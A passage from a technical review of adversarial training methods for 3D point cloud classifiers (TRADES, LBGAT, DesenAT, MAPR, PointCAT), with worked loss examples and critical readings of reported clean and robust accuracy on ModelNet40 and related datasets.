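These figures can't establish how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The undefended model's clean accuracy on ModelNet40 was only 71.0%, 19 points below the adversarially trained model's, probably because only the adversarially trained model had been trained on the dataset's labels. The parameter counts are consistent with this explanation. The adversarially trained model has 40,960 extra parameters on ModelNet40 and 15,360 on ScanObjectNN, exactly what a new classification layer with 1,024 inputs would need for 40 and 15 classes. The PGD attack was also weak, since the undefended model still classified 63.8% of the attacked clouds correctly.

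Other work on adapting pre-trained models has different aims. *Robust Fine-tuning for Pre-trained 3D Point Cloud Models* (2024) builds on a technique that averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) adapts frozen models to withstand accidental data corruption. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines attacks on models that describe point clouds in words and is, by its own account, the first systematic study of the subject. Nobody appears to have compared the clean accuracy of a large 3D model fine-tuned normally with that of the same model fine-tuned against a strong PGD attack.

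## Losses that tie clean and perturbed predictions together

Pre-training gives adversarial training a better starting point, while another group of methods changes the loss. Plain adversarial training compares the prediction for a perturbed cloud with the correct label. These methods compare it with a prediction for the clean version of the same cloud, either in addition to the label or instead of it.

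### Two sources of robust error

The best known of these methods is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues developed for images. It starts from a simple piece of bookkeeping. A classifier makes a robust error on an object if any cloud within the budget, including the untouched one, gets the wrong class. Either the clean cloud already gets the wrong class, or it gets the right one but lies so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push it across. No object can be in both groups, so the two add up exactly:

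robust error = clean error + boundary error

After plain adversarial training, the PointNet of Sun, Cao and colleagues had 87.7% clean accuracy and 37.9% robust accuracy. Its 62.1% robust error therefore consists of 12.3% clean error and 49.8% boundary error. The normally trained network had 11.3% clean error and 88.4% boundary error, so adversarial training raised clean error by one percentage point and reduced boundary error by almost 39.

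Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that reducing boundary error can increase clean error. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows these labels makes no clean errors, but its boundary error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a segment with the other label. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error. This second classifier has the lower robust error, though it would have little practical use.

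Neither term can be used directly as a training loss, because an error count jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced both counts with smooth functions. With two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the predicted class. For the clean error, they apply an ordinary loss φ to f(x) · y, where y is the true label, +1 or −1. For the boundary error, they use the product f(x) · f(x + σ), which is negative when the perturbation has changed the predicted class. The hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), is at least 1 whenever a is zero or negative. The average of the largest value of φ( f(x) · f(x + σ) / λ ) that an attacker can reach is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error. They proved that this is the tightest possible bound that holds for every data distribution. The proof covers only two classes,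 and they call their extension to more classes a heuristic.

### The TRADES loss

In its usual form for many classes, the loss is

CE( p(x), y ) + β · max over σ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + σ) )

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and β = 1/λ sets the weight of the second term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is the sum over all classes of p · ln(p/q). It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, writes TRADES this way and gives β = 6 as the recommended value for CIFAR-10.

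Suppose a network classifies a chair as either "chair" or "table". It assigns the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) to the clean cloud and (0.6, 0.4) to the perturbed one. The cross-entropy on the clean cloud is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226. Adding β times the divergence to the cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.33 at β = 1 and 1.46 at β = 6. Plain adversarial training uses only the perturbed cloud, so its loss would be −ln 0.6, or 0.51.

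Suppose an update lowers the network's confidence on the clean cloud, changing that prediction to (0.7, 0.3), and leaves the perturbed prediction at (0.6, 0.4). The cross-entropy rises to 0.357 and the divergence falls to 0.022. At β = 1 the total loss rises from 0.33 to 0.38, so training would not favour this update, but at β = 6 it falls from 1.46 to 0.49. A large β therefore favours lower confidence on clean clouds when this brings the two predictions closer together, and for objects near the decision boundary, a drop in confidence can easily cause a clean error.

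The correct label appears only in the first term. If the network mistakes a flower pot for a vase and its prediction doesn't change under attack, the second term is zero. Plain adversarial training would instead train the network to predict "flower pot" throughout the region around that cloud. In principle this makes TRADES less sensitive to the doubtful labels in ModelNet40, although nobody seems to have compared the two methods class by class. Because the second term doesn't use labels, it can also be computed on unlabelled shapes, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

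In the inner attack, PGD now looks for the perturbation that maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. It can't start at the clean cloud, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and so has zero gradient. The program therefore adds a little random noise to the cloud first.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same image network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 91.3% at β = 0.1 to 87.0% at β = 1 and 81.7% at β = 5, while robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and 50.6%. On the easier MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, TRADES at β = 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for plain adversarial training. At β = 6 it reached 84.9% and 56.6%. TRADES still has a trade-off on images, but designers can adjust it through β,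 and at some values both accuracies are higher than with plain adversarial training.

### Learning from a clean network's outputs

In TRADES a single network has to supply both predictions. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, split the work between two. The method, LBGAT for short, trains a "natural" network on clean inputs and a robust network on attacked ones. The robust network learns to reproduce the natural network's logits, the raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities:

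MSE( z_robust(x + σ), z_natural(x) ) + CE( p_natural(x), y )

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two lists of scores. In the chair example, logits of (2.20, 0) give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and logits of (0.41, 0) give (0.6, 0.4). The squared differences are 3.21 and 0, so the first term is about 1.6. Only the natural network receives the label. The first term updates both networks, so the natural network also shifts towards scores that the robust network can match. After training, the designer keeps the robust network.

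A normally trained network's scores reflect how classes relate as well as which class is right. For an image of a dog that looks rather like a cat, the score for cat is higher than the score for truck. Cui and colleagues argue that adversarial training erodes these relations, since an attacker can push an image towards any class, and that training the robust network to copy the normally trained network's scores preserves them. When they also trained the robust network on the labels, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by two points and its clean accuracy hardly changed.

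LBGAT can include the TRADES divergence as an extra term with weight α. Without that term (α = 0), it reached 70.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, compared with 56.5% for TRADES at β = 6 and 78.8% for normal training. Under Auto Attack, LBGAT reached 27.1% and TRADES 26.9%. Nearly all of the improvement over TRADES was in clean accuracy, which makes the point-cloud results surprising.

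### TRADES and LBGAT on point clouds

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *PointCAT*, ran TRADES (with β = 1) and LBGAT (with α = 0) on ModelNet40 as baselines for their own contrastive method. They trained all the baselines with a perturbation limit of 0.04 and four inner steps. For testing, they used 50-step targeted attacks with a limit of 0.08, twice the training limit, and 10-step untargeted attacks with a limit of 0.02, half the training limit. These limits are Euclidean, but the formula for the step size suggests that they refer to the typical change per coordinate. A limit of 0.08 would then allow a total displacement of 0.08 × √3,072, or about 4.4.

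The table gives clean accuracy and the success rates of PGD. A lower success rate means a more robust network.

| Network | Measure (%) | Normal | Plain AT | TRADES | LBGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | clean accuracy | 89.32 | 87.44 | 86.59 | 81.69 |
| | targeted attack succeeds | 99.31 | 82.66 | 89.14 | 53.20 |
| | untargeted attack succeeds | 99.96 | 82.62 | 90.48 | 86.22 |
| PointNet++ | clean accuracy | 91.94 | 86.91 | 89.38 | 78.19 |
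| | targeted attack succeeds | 92.02 | 50.36 | 47.97 | 53.83 |
| | untargeted attack succeeds | 92.91 | 74.31 | 71.76 | 72.00 |
| DGCNN | clean accuracy | 92.34 | 86.91 | 90.40 | 84.00 |
| | targeted attack succeeds | 92.26 | 61.75 | 57.17 | 49.26 |
| | untargeted attack succeeds | 94.65 | 74.11 | 73.62 | 71.64 |
| CurveNet | clean accuracy | 93.80 | 89.26 | 90.84 | 85.74 |
| | targeted attack succeeds | 92.22 | 51.99 | 58.43 | 42.33 |
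| | untargeted attack succeeds | 89.75 | 60.45 | 74.11 | 61.18 |

TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 to 3.0 points, while plain adversarial training lowered it by about 5 points on every network except PointNet. On PointNet++ and DGCNN, TRADES preserved more clean accuracy without making PGD more successful, which looks like a real improvement. On CurveNet, clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher with TRADES than with plain adversarial training, but the success rate of untargeted PGD was 13.7 points higher. On PointNet, TRADES was worse than plain adversarial training on all three measures.

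Two other attacks, an untargeted single-step attack and an untargeted iterative attack that carries momentum from one step to the next, succeeded more often against TRADES than against plain adversarial training on all four networks. On PointNet++, the momentum attack's success rate was 54.9% against plain adversarial training and 73.1% against TRADES. TRADES at β = 1 therefore seems to sit nearer the accurate end of the trade-off, as it does on images. Huang and colleagues tested no other value of β. On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by six points and lowered clean accuracy by about five. Whether β has a similar effect on point clouds is unknown, so the comparison can't show that TRADES is worse than another method at equal clean accuracy.

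The plain baseline was also rather poor. It lowered DGCNN's clean accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 0.9 in the experiments of Sun, Cao and colleagues, where plain adversarial training left DGCNN at 90.6%, slightly above the 90.4% of TRADES. The attacks and training recipes differ, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, but part of TRADES's apparent advantage in clean accuracy may come from the baseline's settings.

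Some of TRADES's advantage in clean accuracy may also come from training on clean clouds, which plain adversarial training does not do, rather than from the divergence. Adding clean examples to training raised both clean and robust accuracy for *APC*, the method that counteracts perturbations before classification. A fairer comparison would be between TRADES and the weighted sum of clean and perturbed cross-entropy described in the first section, which Huang and colleagues did not include.

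LBGAT's results were the opposite of its results on images. It lost 7.6 to 13.7 points of clean accuracy and had the lowest clean accuracy on every network. Targeted attacks succeeded much less often against it, except for PGD on PointNet++. But untargeted PGD succeeded about as often as against plain adversarial training, or slightly more often on PointNet and CurveNet. Attackers often produced a wrong class other than the one they had chosen.

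Huang and colleagues also measured the share of objects that PointNet still classified correctly under a weaker version of the targeted attack. The share was 16.7% with LBGAT, 10.8% with plain adversarial training and 10.7% with TRADES. LBGAT's lead of about 6 points is much smaller than the gap of almost 30 points in targeted success rates.

Because so much clean accuracy is lost, it also matters how the untargeted rates are defined. If LBGAT's 72.0% on PointNet++ includes every error under attack, its robust accuracy is 28.0%. If it covers only objects the network classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy is 28.0% of 78.2%, or 21.9%, which is slightly below the 22.3% for plain adversarial training. TRADES has the highest robust accuracy under both definitions, with 28.2% under the first and 25.2% under the second.

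It is unclear why LBGAT does so badly on point clouds. One possible cause is tuning. The baselines used the same learning rate and budget as Huang and colleagues' own method, but that method had different loss weights for PointNet than for the other networks, while LBGAT and TRADES each had a single setting. Another possible cause is the joint training, because a natural network that adapts to the network it is trained with may become a worse teacher. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with a fixed, pretrained natural network kept 1.4 to 1.9 points more clean accuracy. Nobody appears to have tried that version on point clouds.

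On ShapeNetPart, used here as a 16-class classification task, all the drops in clean accuracy were smaller. TRADES lowered it by at most 0.7 points and LBGAT by 0.5 to 3.8, from baselines of about 99%. Plain adversarial training lowered it by less than one point on three networks and by 3.9 on PointNet++. This fits the pattern seen elsewhere, in which models gain robustness with little loss of clean accuracy when the classes are easy to tell apart.

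### Training without the most influential points

Accidental damage is a different threat from an attack, and Tian and colleagues built their method, DesenAT, for damage such as sensor noise, occlusion and distortion. Their Shapley values had shown that a normally trained network relies heavily on a few points. DesenAT takes those points away during training. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
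2. Use this network to compute the Shapley value of every point in every training cloud.
3. Delete the points with the highest values. A random ratio r between 0.5 and 1 sets how many. The paper calls r an exclusion rate, but a rate of 1 would leave no points, so it is more likely the share that remains.
4. Deform what is left with a random 3 × 3 matrix k and add random noise δ:

x_adv = k · F(x, r) + δ

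F is the filter from the third step. The program draws a deformation at random instead of searching for the worst one, even though the paper's training goal has an inner maximum, as in ordinary adversarial training. Only the choice of points depends on a network's weaknesses.

Deleting points destroys information, so the network also learns from its own prediction for the intact cloud, a technique called self-distillation. Let p be the probabilities for the clean cloud and q those for the altered one. Tian and colleagues form two tables with one entry for each pair of classes, A with the entries pᵢpⱼ and B with the entries pᵢqⱼ, and define the distillation loss as

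− Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · ln Bᵢⱼ

The distillation loss in DesenAT, described as a graph of relations between classes, simplifies to 2 · H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), because the logarithm of a product is a sum and the probabilities add up to 1. The entropy H(p) measures how undecided the clean prediction is, and KL(p ‖ q) is the same divergence as in TRADES. The full loss, at the weight used in the paper, adds the cross-entropy with the correct label for both clouds. For the chair example, the entropy is 0.325, so the distillation loss is 0.65 + 0.226, or 0.88. The two label losses are 0.105 and 0.511, which brings the total to 1.49. DesenAT thus resembles TRADES at β = 1 with two additions, a label loss on the perturbed cloud and a term that favours confident clean predictions. *Joint graph entropy knowledge distillation for point cloud classification and robustness against corruptions* (2025) uses a similar distillation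 between original and corrupted clouds.

DesenAT slightly raised clean accuracy on ModelNet40 for all four networks that Tian and colleagues tried. PointNet++ went from 91.25% to 92.14%, PointNetMeta-S from 91.73% to 92.46%, and two versions of APES, a transformer, from 92.67% to 93.11% and from 93.23% to 93.35%. These gains are unremarkable, since the normally trained networks had no data augmentation, which made them easier to beat. For PointNetMeta-S, all four rival methods that mix parts of different training clouds did better than DesenAT, by up to 0.7 points.

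The larger effect was on damaged clouds. ModelNet40-C is a copy of the ModelNet40 test set with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. PointNet++'s average accuracy on it rose from 76.6% to 85.1%. Deleting random points during training barely helped (76.8%), whereas deleting the influential ones gave 80.5% and deforming the clouds gave 80.3%. Combining these two methods gave 83.1%, and adding distillation raised accuracy to 85.1%. Accuracy on occluded clouds was still only 52.4%.

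Tian and colleagues did not test DesenAT against gradient attacks. DesenAT shows that a network can learn to cope with missing and distorted points without losing clean accuracy, but random distortions explore far less of the region around each point cloud than PGD does. A network trained this way could still lose clean accuracy if it were made robust to attacks.

Adversarial training did little to protect PointNet against this kind of damage. In Huang and colleagues' tests, its error rate on ModelNet40-C was 26.3% after normal training, 25.3% after plain adversarial training, 26.0% with TRADES and 32.0% with LBGAT. LBGAT's higher error is no larger than expected from its drop in accuracy on clean clouds.

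### The manifold-misalignment hypothesis

*Beyond Defenses*, the 2026 paper that supplied the earlier adversarial-training results for five networks, proposes MAPR (Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition), a method that needs no attack during training. An object's surface is a two-dimensional manifold, meaning that it may curve but looks flat up close. Distances measured along the surface, called intrinsic distances, are properties of the shape itself. A network assigns features to the points on the surface. MAPR is based on the hypothesis that attacks succeed because these features stretch the surface unevenly, so that a tiny step in one direction changes the features enormously while a step in another direction hardly changes them.

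The paper expresses the unevenness as

μ(x) = σ_max( J(x) ) / σ_min( J(x) )

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes as the input moves. Its largest and smallest singular values, σ_max and σ_min, measure how much it stretches a small input step in the most and least sensitive directions. If a step of 0.01 changes the features by 1 in the most sensitive direction and by 0.01 in the least sensitive, μ is 100.

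This explanation is close to the fragile-features account, but it uses geometry to define which signals count as fragile. The paper reports no value of μ for any trained network, so its support for the hypothesis is indirect and rests on MAPR's accuracy. The paper also says that a robust classifier should respond weakly to changes along the surface and strongly to changes that leave it. But PGD moves points in any direction that raises the loss, including straight off the surface, so even perfect alignment in this sense would not obviously protect against it.

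### How MAPR works

MAPR first gives the network more information about each point. It links every point to its 20 nearest neighbours, gives closer neighbours larger weights, and scales each point's weights to add up to 1. It then replaces each point's coordinates with the weighted average of its neighbours' coordinates. Repeating this step averages over wider neighbourhoods. The network receives the averaged coordinates after 1, 2, 4 and 8 repetitions, which makes 12 features per point. One more feature estimates curvature as the distance between a point and the average of its neighbours. This distance is close to zero in the middle of a flat table top and larger at the edge.

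The last four features apply the same averaging to a list of ones and should describe sampling density. But if the program scales the weights as the paper describes, the average is always one, so these features would be constant and carry no information. Each point has 20 inputs, including the original x, y and z, of which 16 would vary.

The second component is a consistency loss. The program makes a second version x′ of each cloud with a small random rotation and random noise, and computes the added features Φ for both. The loss is

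D( p(x), p(x′) ) / ( ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² + a small constant )

D is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), these are 0.226 and 0.311, so D is 0.269. The loss is then 0.54 if the squared change in the features is 0.5, and 0.13 if it is 2. It is largest when the prediction changes but the local geometry barely does. The full training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean cloud plus this term, whose weight grows over the first 15 rounds.

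The denominator does not fully match the theory. Rotation leaves the shape unchanged, so intrinsic features should not change either, and the loss should severely penalize any change in the prediction. But 12 of the features are averaged coordinates, which rotate with the object, so a larger rotation increases the denominator and weakens the penalty.

Training with MAPR takes 2 to 2.5 times as long as normal training and about half as long as adversarial training with PGD. The table shows clean accuracy before and after MAPR, then average accuracy over eight attacks for normal training, adversarial training and MAPR, in that order.

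| Network | ModelNet40, clean (%) | ModelNet40, attacked (%) | ScanObjectNN, clean (%) | ScanObjectNN, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.0 → 89.8 | 37.9 / 44.2 / 53.1 | 67.8 → 69.6 | 17.7 / 20.7 / 22.8 |
| PointNet++ | 91.3 → 90.2 | 42.6 / 49.1 / 69.9 | 79.5 → 74.6 | 23.3 / 28.0 / 37.5 |
| DGCNN | 91.4 → 91.4 | 45.6 / 66.0 / 65.7 | 76.8 → 78.4 | 26.2 / 34.5 / 32.3 |
| CurveNet | 90.3 → 91.2 | 66.2 / 71.5 / 74.1 | 76.3 → 80.1 | 35.9 / 41.8 / 42.6 |
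| PointMLP | 89.7 → 91.0 | 42.9 / 56.6 / 72.6 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 26.6 / 33.0 / 38.6 |

Compared with normal training, the average gain in accuracy under attack was 20.02 points on ModelNet40 and 8.83 on ScanObjectNN. Compared with adversarial training, which used a very small Euclidean budget, the gains were about 9.6 and 3.2 points. Clean accuracy rose in six of the ten cases, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The only large drop was 4.9 points, for PointNet++ on ScanObjectNN. PointNet++ also had the largest gain under attack of the five networks on that dataset, and the authors call this a stronger trade-off.

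The clean figures probably make MAPR look slightly better than it is. The weight of its consistency loss was chosen from six values for each network to give the highest clean accuracy, while the adversarial-training baseline had a fixed weight. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, so the choice may well have used test accuracy.

The average over eight attacks also hides how much they varied in strength. Deleting 100 points hardly reduced the accuracy of even the normally trained networks. Against the L∞ version of PGD on ScanObjectNN, MAPR raised PointNet's accuracy from 1.5% to 6.0% and PointMLP's from 0.4% to 6.2%, so both remained nearly defenceless.

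### Whether the attacks reached the added features

Moving a point changes its three coordinates as well as the averaged coordinates and curvature of that point and its neighbours. A full white-box attack has to recompute these features at every step and follow the gradient back through them to the coordinates. If the gradient calculation treats them as constants, it covers only three of the network's 20 inputs, and the attack may move points in poor directions. *Beyond Defenses* doesn't say which kind of attack it used. Even in a full attack, the choice of neighbours has no gradient, a difficulty known from DGCNN.

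One way to look for hidden gradients, as with DGCNN and PCT earlier, is to check whether PGD is less effective than an attack that doesn't use the network's own gradients. The comparison here is a transfer attack, which averages gradients from several substitute networks. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 under both attacks.

| Network | Normal training, L∞ PGD / transfer (%) | MAPR, L∞ PGD / transfer (%) |
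|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 11.4 / 2.4 | 32.8 / 23.1 |
| PointNet++ | 11.6 / 9.3 | 61.8 / 47.5 |
| DGCNN | 7.5 / 39.2 | 50.2 / 47.2 |
| CurveNet | 63.9 / 60.8 | 69.5 / 66.0 |
| PointMLP | 10.8 / 21.6 | 55.8 / 50.9 |

With MAPR, the transfer attack was stronger than 20-step PGD on all five networks. This is a warning sign of hidden gradients, but not proof. The transfer attack was also stronger on three of the normally trained networks, which have no added features, so it may be a stronger attack in general. For DGCNN and PointMLP, however, PGD was stronger until MAPR was added, and for PointNet++ the transfer attack's lead grew from about 2 points to 14.

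The ablation, which switched off one component at a time, gives mixed evidence. With the added features but no consistency loss, PointNet++ scored 8.6% against L∞ PGD, less than without the features, which suggests that the features alone do not block the gradient. It scored 11.5% with the loss alone and 61.8% with both. The two components may complement each other, as the authors conclude, or the loss may make the network rely on the smoothed features instead of the raw coordinates, so that an attack which ignores those features stops working. Sun, Koenig and colleagues warned that hidden gradients give no true robustness, and testing this network with the gradient-free attacks that exposed DGCNN and PCT would help settle which explanation is right.

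Until someone runs such a test, the version with only the consistency loss gives the safer estimate, because its network takes only coordinates as input. It improved average accuracy under attack by 6.8 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 3.9 on ScanObjectNN, which is about a third and just under half of the full version's gains. More than half of the ModelNet40 improvement came from the attack that adds 100 points to each cloud, where PointMLP's accuracy rose from 6.3% to 76.1%. Against L∞ PGD, the same model's accuracy fell from 10.8% to 4.6%.

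## Contrastive adversarial training

TRADES and LBGAT compare a network's outputs for clean and perturbed clouds. Contrastive methods compare features instead, and they also compare each cloud with other clouds, so that the features of a chair end up close to those of other chairs and far from those of tables. If the classes lie far apart, an attacker has to change a cloud's features a lot to change its predicted class, and clean clouds should be easier to classify too. In principle, such training could add robustness with little loss of clean accuracy.

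### Learning by comparison

In label-free contrastive learning, a program makes two altered versions of every cloud, for instance by rotating or cropping it, and the network turns each version into a list of numbers, or vector. Training gives the two versions of a cloud similar vectors and different clouds dissimilar ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For a vector zᵢ and its partner zⱼ, the loss is

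ℓᵢ = −ln( exp( sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ ) / Σ_{s≠i} exp( sim(zᵢ, z_s)/τ ) )

The sum runs over all other vectors in the batch. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch contains a chair, a perturbed copy of it, a second chair, a table and a lamp. The first chair's similarity is 0.8 to its copy, 0.6 to the second chair, 0.5 to the table and 0.1 to the lamp. Dividing each similarity by τ = 0.1 and exponentiating gives 2,981, 403, 148 and 3. The copy's share of the total is 84%, so the loss is −ln 0.84, or 0.17. At τ = 1, the copy's share would be only 33%. If a stronger perturbation lowers the copy's similarity to 0.4, its share at τ = 0.1 falls to 9% and the loss rises to 2.41.

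Without labels, the program treats the second chair as just another object to push away. It even pushes this chair away harder than the table, because the chair is more similar. The supervised contrastive loss corrects this by counting every cloud of the same class as a partner and averaging over all of them:

ℓᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{j in P(i)} ln( exp( sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ ) / Σ_{s≠i} exp( sim(zᵢ, z_s)/τ ) )

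P(i) is the set of partners of cloud i. In the example, the copy contributes 0.17 and the second chair, with a share of 11%, contributes 2.17, so the average is 1.17. With two partners, the loss cannot fall below −ln ½, or 0.69, which it reaches when the partners have equal shares and the other objects have none.

### PointCAT's prototypes and learned attacker

PointCAT is an adversarial training method built around the supervised loss. Huang and colleagues posted it as a preprint in 2022. In the 2024 journal version, they describe its main idea as constraining features instead of logits, which is how it differs from LBGAT. The network consists of an encoder, which computes the features, and a last layer, which turns them into class scores. A small extra network called a projector sits on top of the encoder only during training, and all the contrastive losses use its output.

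For every batch, the program first updates one prototype for each class, a point in feature space that stands for the centre of the class. The obvious choice would be the average features of the training chairs. PointCAT instead searches for an artificial input ψ that the network classifies as a chair as clearly as possible, by maximising

score of class y for ψ − highest score of any other class for ψ

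The encoder's features for the resulting ψ are the prototype. The search starts from random noise, and ψ need not look like a chair. In the PointNet settings that Huang and colleagues published with their code, the program takes 500 steps to find the first prototypes, then 10 steps per batch to update them as the network changes.

The second stage replaces PGD. A separate network, the noise generator, takes in a clean cloud x and produces a displacement for every point. The program scales the displacements to fit a Euclidean limit and adds them to the cloud. The generator learns by minimising two losses:

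L_gap = −average of exp( −sim(z, z′)/τ )

L_esc = −average of exp( −sim(z′, ω_y)/τ )

Here z and z′ are the projected features of the clean and noisy clouds, and ω_y is the projected prototype of the correct class. The "gap" loss falls when the noise makes a cloud's features differ more from those of the clean version. The "escape" loss falls when the noise moves them away from the centre of their class. The generator minimises L_gap + β · L_esc, with four weight updates per batch.

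At τ = 0.1, the value PointCAT uses, the gap loss is −0.0001 for a similarity of 0.9, −0.007 for 0.5 and −1 for 0. A small drop in similarity therefore lowers the loss almost 150 times as much at 0 as at 0.5, so the clouds that the noise already disturbs most dominate the generator's training. PGD takes the same number of steps on every cloud. However, the generator keeps what it has learned from one batch to the next, whereas PGD starts afresh each time.

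### Training the classifier

The program then updates the encoder and projector by applying the supervised contrastive loss to the clean and noisy clouds together. Each cloud has at least one partner, its own noisy or clean version, and has more if the batch contains other objects of its class. According to *3D-ANC*, ModelNet40 has about 900 chairs and fewer than a tenth as many bowls. A batch of 64, the size used for PointNet, contains about six chairs on average but less than one bowl, so for rare classes the supervised loss often works much like the label-free one.

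Two centralising losses, one for the clean cloud and one for the noisy cloud, pull features towards the correct prototype and away from the others:

ℓ_cen = −ln( exp( sim(z, ω_y)/τ ) / Σ_{t≠y} exp( sim(z, ω_t)/τ ) )

The temperature here is 0.25. Suppose there are three classes and a clean chair has similarities of 0.7 to the chair prototype, 0.4 to the table prototype and 0 to the lamp prototype. The loss is −1.02. If noise lowers the similarity to the chair prototype to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.58. The loss can be negative because its denominator leaves out the correct class, so unlike the supervised contrastive loss, it keeps rewarding greater separation after the correct class has the highest similarity.

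The full loss is the average contrastive loss plus α times the centralising losses. It doesn't train the last layer, so after each epoch the method trains that layer with ordinary cross-entropy while the encoder stays fixed. During the first epoch the layer's weights are still random, so the earliest prototypes are largely arbitrary.

### Clean accuracy with PointCAT

The table compares PointCAT with the normally trained networks and the plain adversarial training that Huang and colleagues ran on ModelNet40.

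| Network | Normal (%) | Plain AT (%) | PointCAT (%) | Cost of plain AT (points) | Cost of PointCAT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.32 | 87.44 | 87.97 | 1.88 | 1.35 |
| PointNet++ | 91.94 | 86.91 | 91.33 | 5.03 | 0.61 |
| DGCNN | 92.34 | 86.91 | 91.25 | 5.43 | 1.09 |
| CurveNet | 93.80 | 89.26 | 90.84 | 4.54 | 2.96 |

PointCAT recovered more than four percentage points of clean accuracy on PointNet++ and DGCNN, but only half a point on PointNet, or about 13 test objects. TRADES had the same clean accuracy as PointCAT on CurveNet and was 0.9 to 2.0 points lower on the other three networks.

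As with TRADES, part of this gain may come from the poor baseline. PointCAT reduces clean accuracy on PointNet and DGCNN slightly more than plain adversarial training did in the 2021 experiments of Sun, Cao and colleagues.

The choice of settings also adds some uncertainty. Huang and colleagues varied the three temperatures, one at a time, on PointNet. Clean accuracy ranged from 87.12% to 88.21%, a spread twice PointCAT's lead over plain adversarial training on that network. Untargeted PGD succeeded 67.99% of the time against the chosen combination, compared with 68.1% to 74.9% for the six alternatives. ModelNet40 has no separate validation set, so the team probably chose the temperatures using the test objects.

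### Results under attack

The attacks included PGD, which raises the loss within a fixed budget, and Carlini and Wagner's C&W, which searches for a small change that produces the wrong class. The table shows attack success rates for plain adversarial training and then PointCAT, so lower is better.

| Network | Targeted PGD (%) | Untargeted PGD (%) | Targeted C&W (%) | Untargeted C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
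| PointNet | 82.66 → 24.07 | 82.62 → 67.99 | 94.73 → 36.10 | 93.40 → 85.94 |
| PointNet++ | 50.36 → 49.51 | 74.31 → 53.53 | 31.60 → 28.24 | 60.45 → 40.32 |
| DGCNN | 61.75 → 44.37 | 74.11 → 51.34 | 72.93 → 69.25 | 98.14 → 96.96 |
| CurveNet | 51.99 → 36.67 | 60.45 → 44.29 | 67.46 → 83.59 | 92.06 → 90.11 |

PointCAT lowered the success rate of untargeted PGD by 15 to 23 percentage points on every network. It was much less effective against C&W. Untargeted C&W still succeeded against 86% of the objects on PointNet and more than 90% on DGCNN and CurveNet, and on CurveNet, targeted C&W succeeded more often against PointCAT than against plain adversarial training. This form of C&W has no fixed budget, so a high success rate may reflect large distortions. The preprint's results don't include the size of the distortions, so they don't show whether PointCAT forced the attacker to move points farther.

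The drop in targeted PGD's success rate on PointNet, from 82.66% to 24.07%, makes PointCAT's gain in robust accuracy look much larger than it is. In a separate test with a weaker targeted PGD attack, PointCAT classified 35.66% of the objects correctly, about 25 points more than plain adversarial training (10.82%), while normal training reached 1.18%. Even if the weaker attack reached its target class as often as the stronger one, about 40% of the objects must have been assigned to a class that was neither the correct one nor the target.

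PointCAT's advantage narrowed further under Auto Attack, which succeeded against PointNet on 95.30% of objects after normal training, 65.19% after plain adversarial training and 63.90% with PointCAT. The 1.3-point lead over plain adversarial training is about 32 test objects, whereas the lead under untargeted PGD was almost 15 points. Auto Attack adapts its step size and tries several losses, so PGD may be missing perturbations that work against PointCAT. Huang and colleagues also left out Square Attack, the only component of Auto Attack that doesn't need gradients, because it was designed for images. Their tests could therefore have missed hidden gradients of the kind that inflated DGCNN's results in 2021.

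PointCAT's advantage was much clearer against three attacks designed for point clouds. The success rate of 3D-Adv, the attack by Xiang and colleagues, was 94.81% against plain adversarial training and 37.07% against PointCAT. The rate fell from 78.61% to 57.54% for AdvPC, which uses an autoencoder to make attacks transfer better, and from 99.60% to 74.27% for GeoA³, which tries to preserve surface curvature. None of these attacks was designed to exploit PointCAT's losses. An attacker who knew those losses could, for example, push a cloud's features directly towards the prototype of another class.

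On ShapeNetPart, PointCAT reached 98.61% clean accuracy with PointNet and 99.20% with PointNet++, compared with 98.71% and 99.03% for normal training. Untargeted PGD succeeded on 18.41% of objects with PointNet and 12.70% with PointNet++, compared with 62.56% and 56.82% after plain adversarial training. In the preprint, all eleven PointCAT figures for clean accuracy and attacks on this dataset are identical for DGCNN and CurveNet. This is almost certainly a copying error, so neither set is reliable evidence.

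### Which parts of PointCAT matter

Huang and colleagues removed the components one at a time on PointNet. The third column shows accuracy on clouds with 8% random noise, and the last two show PGD success rates.

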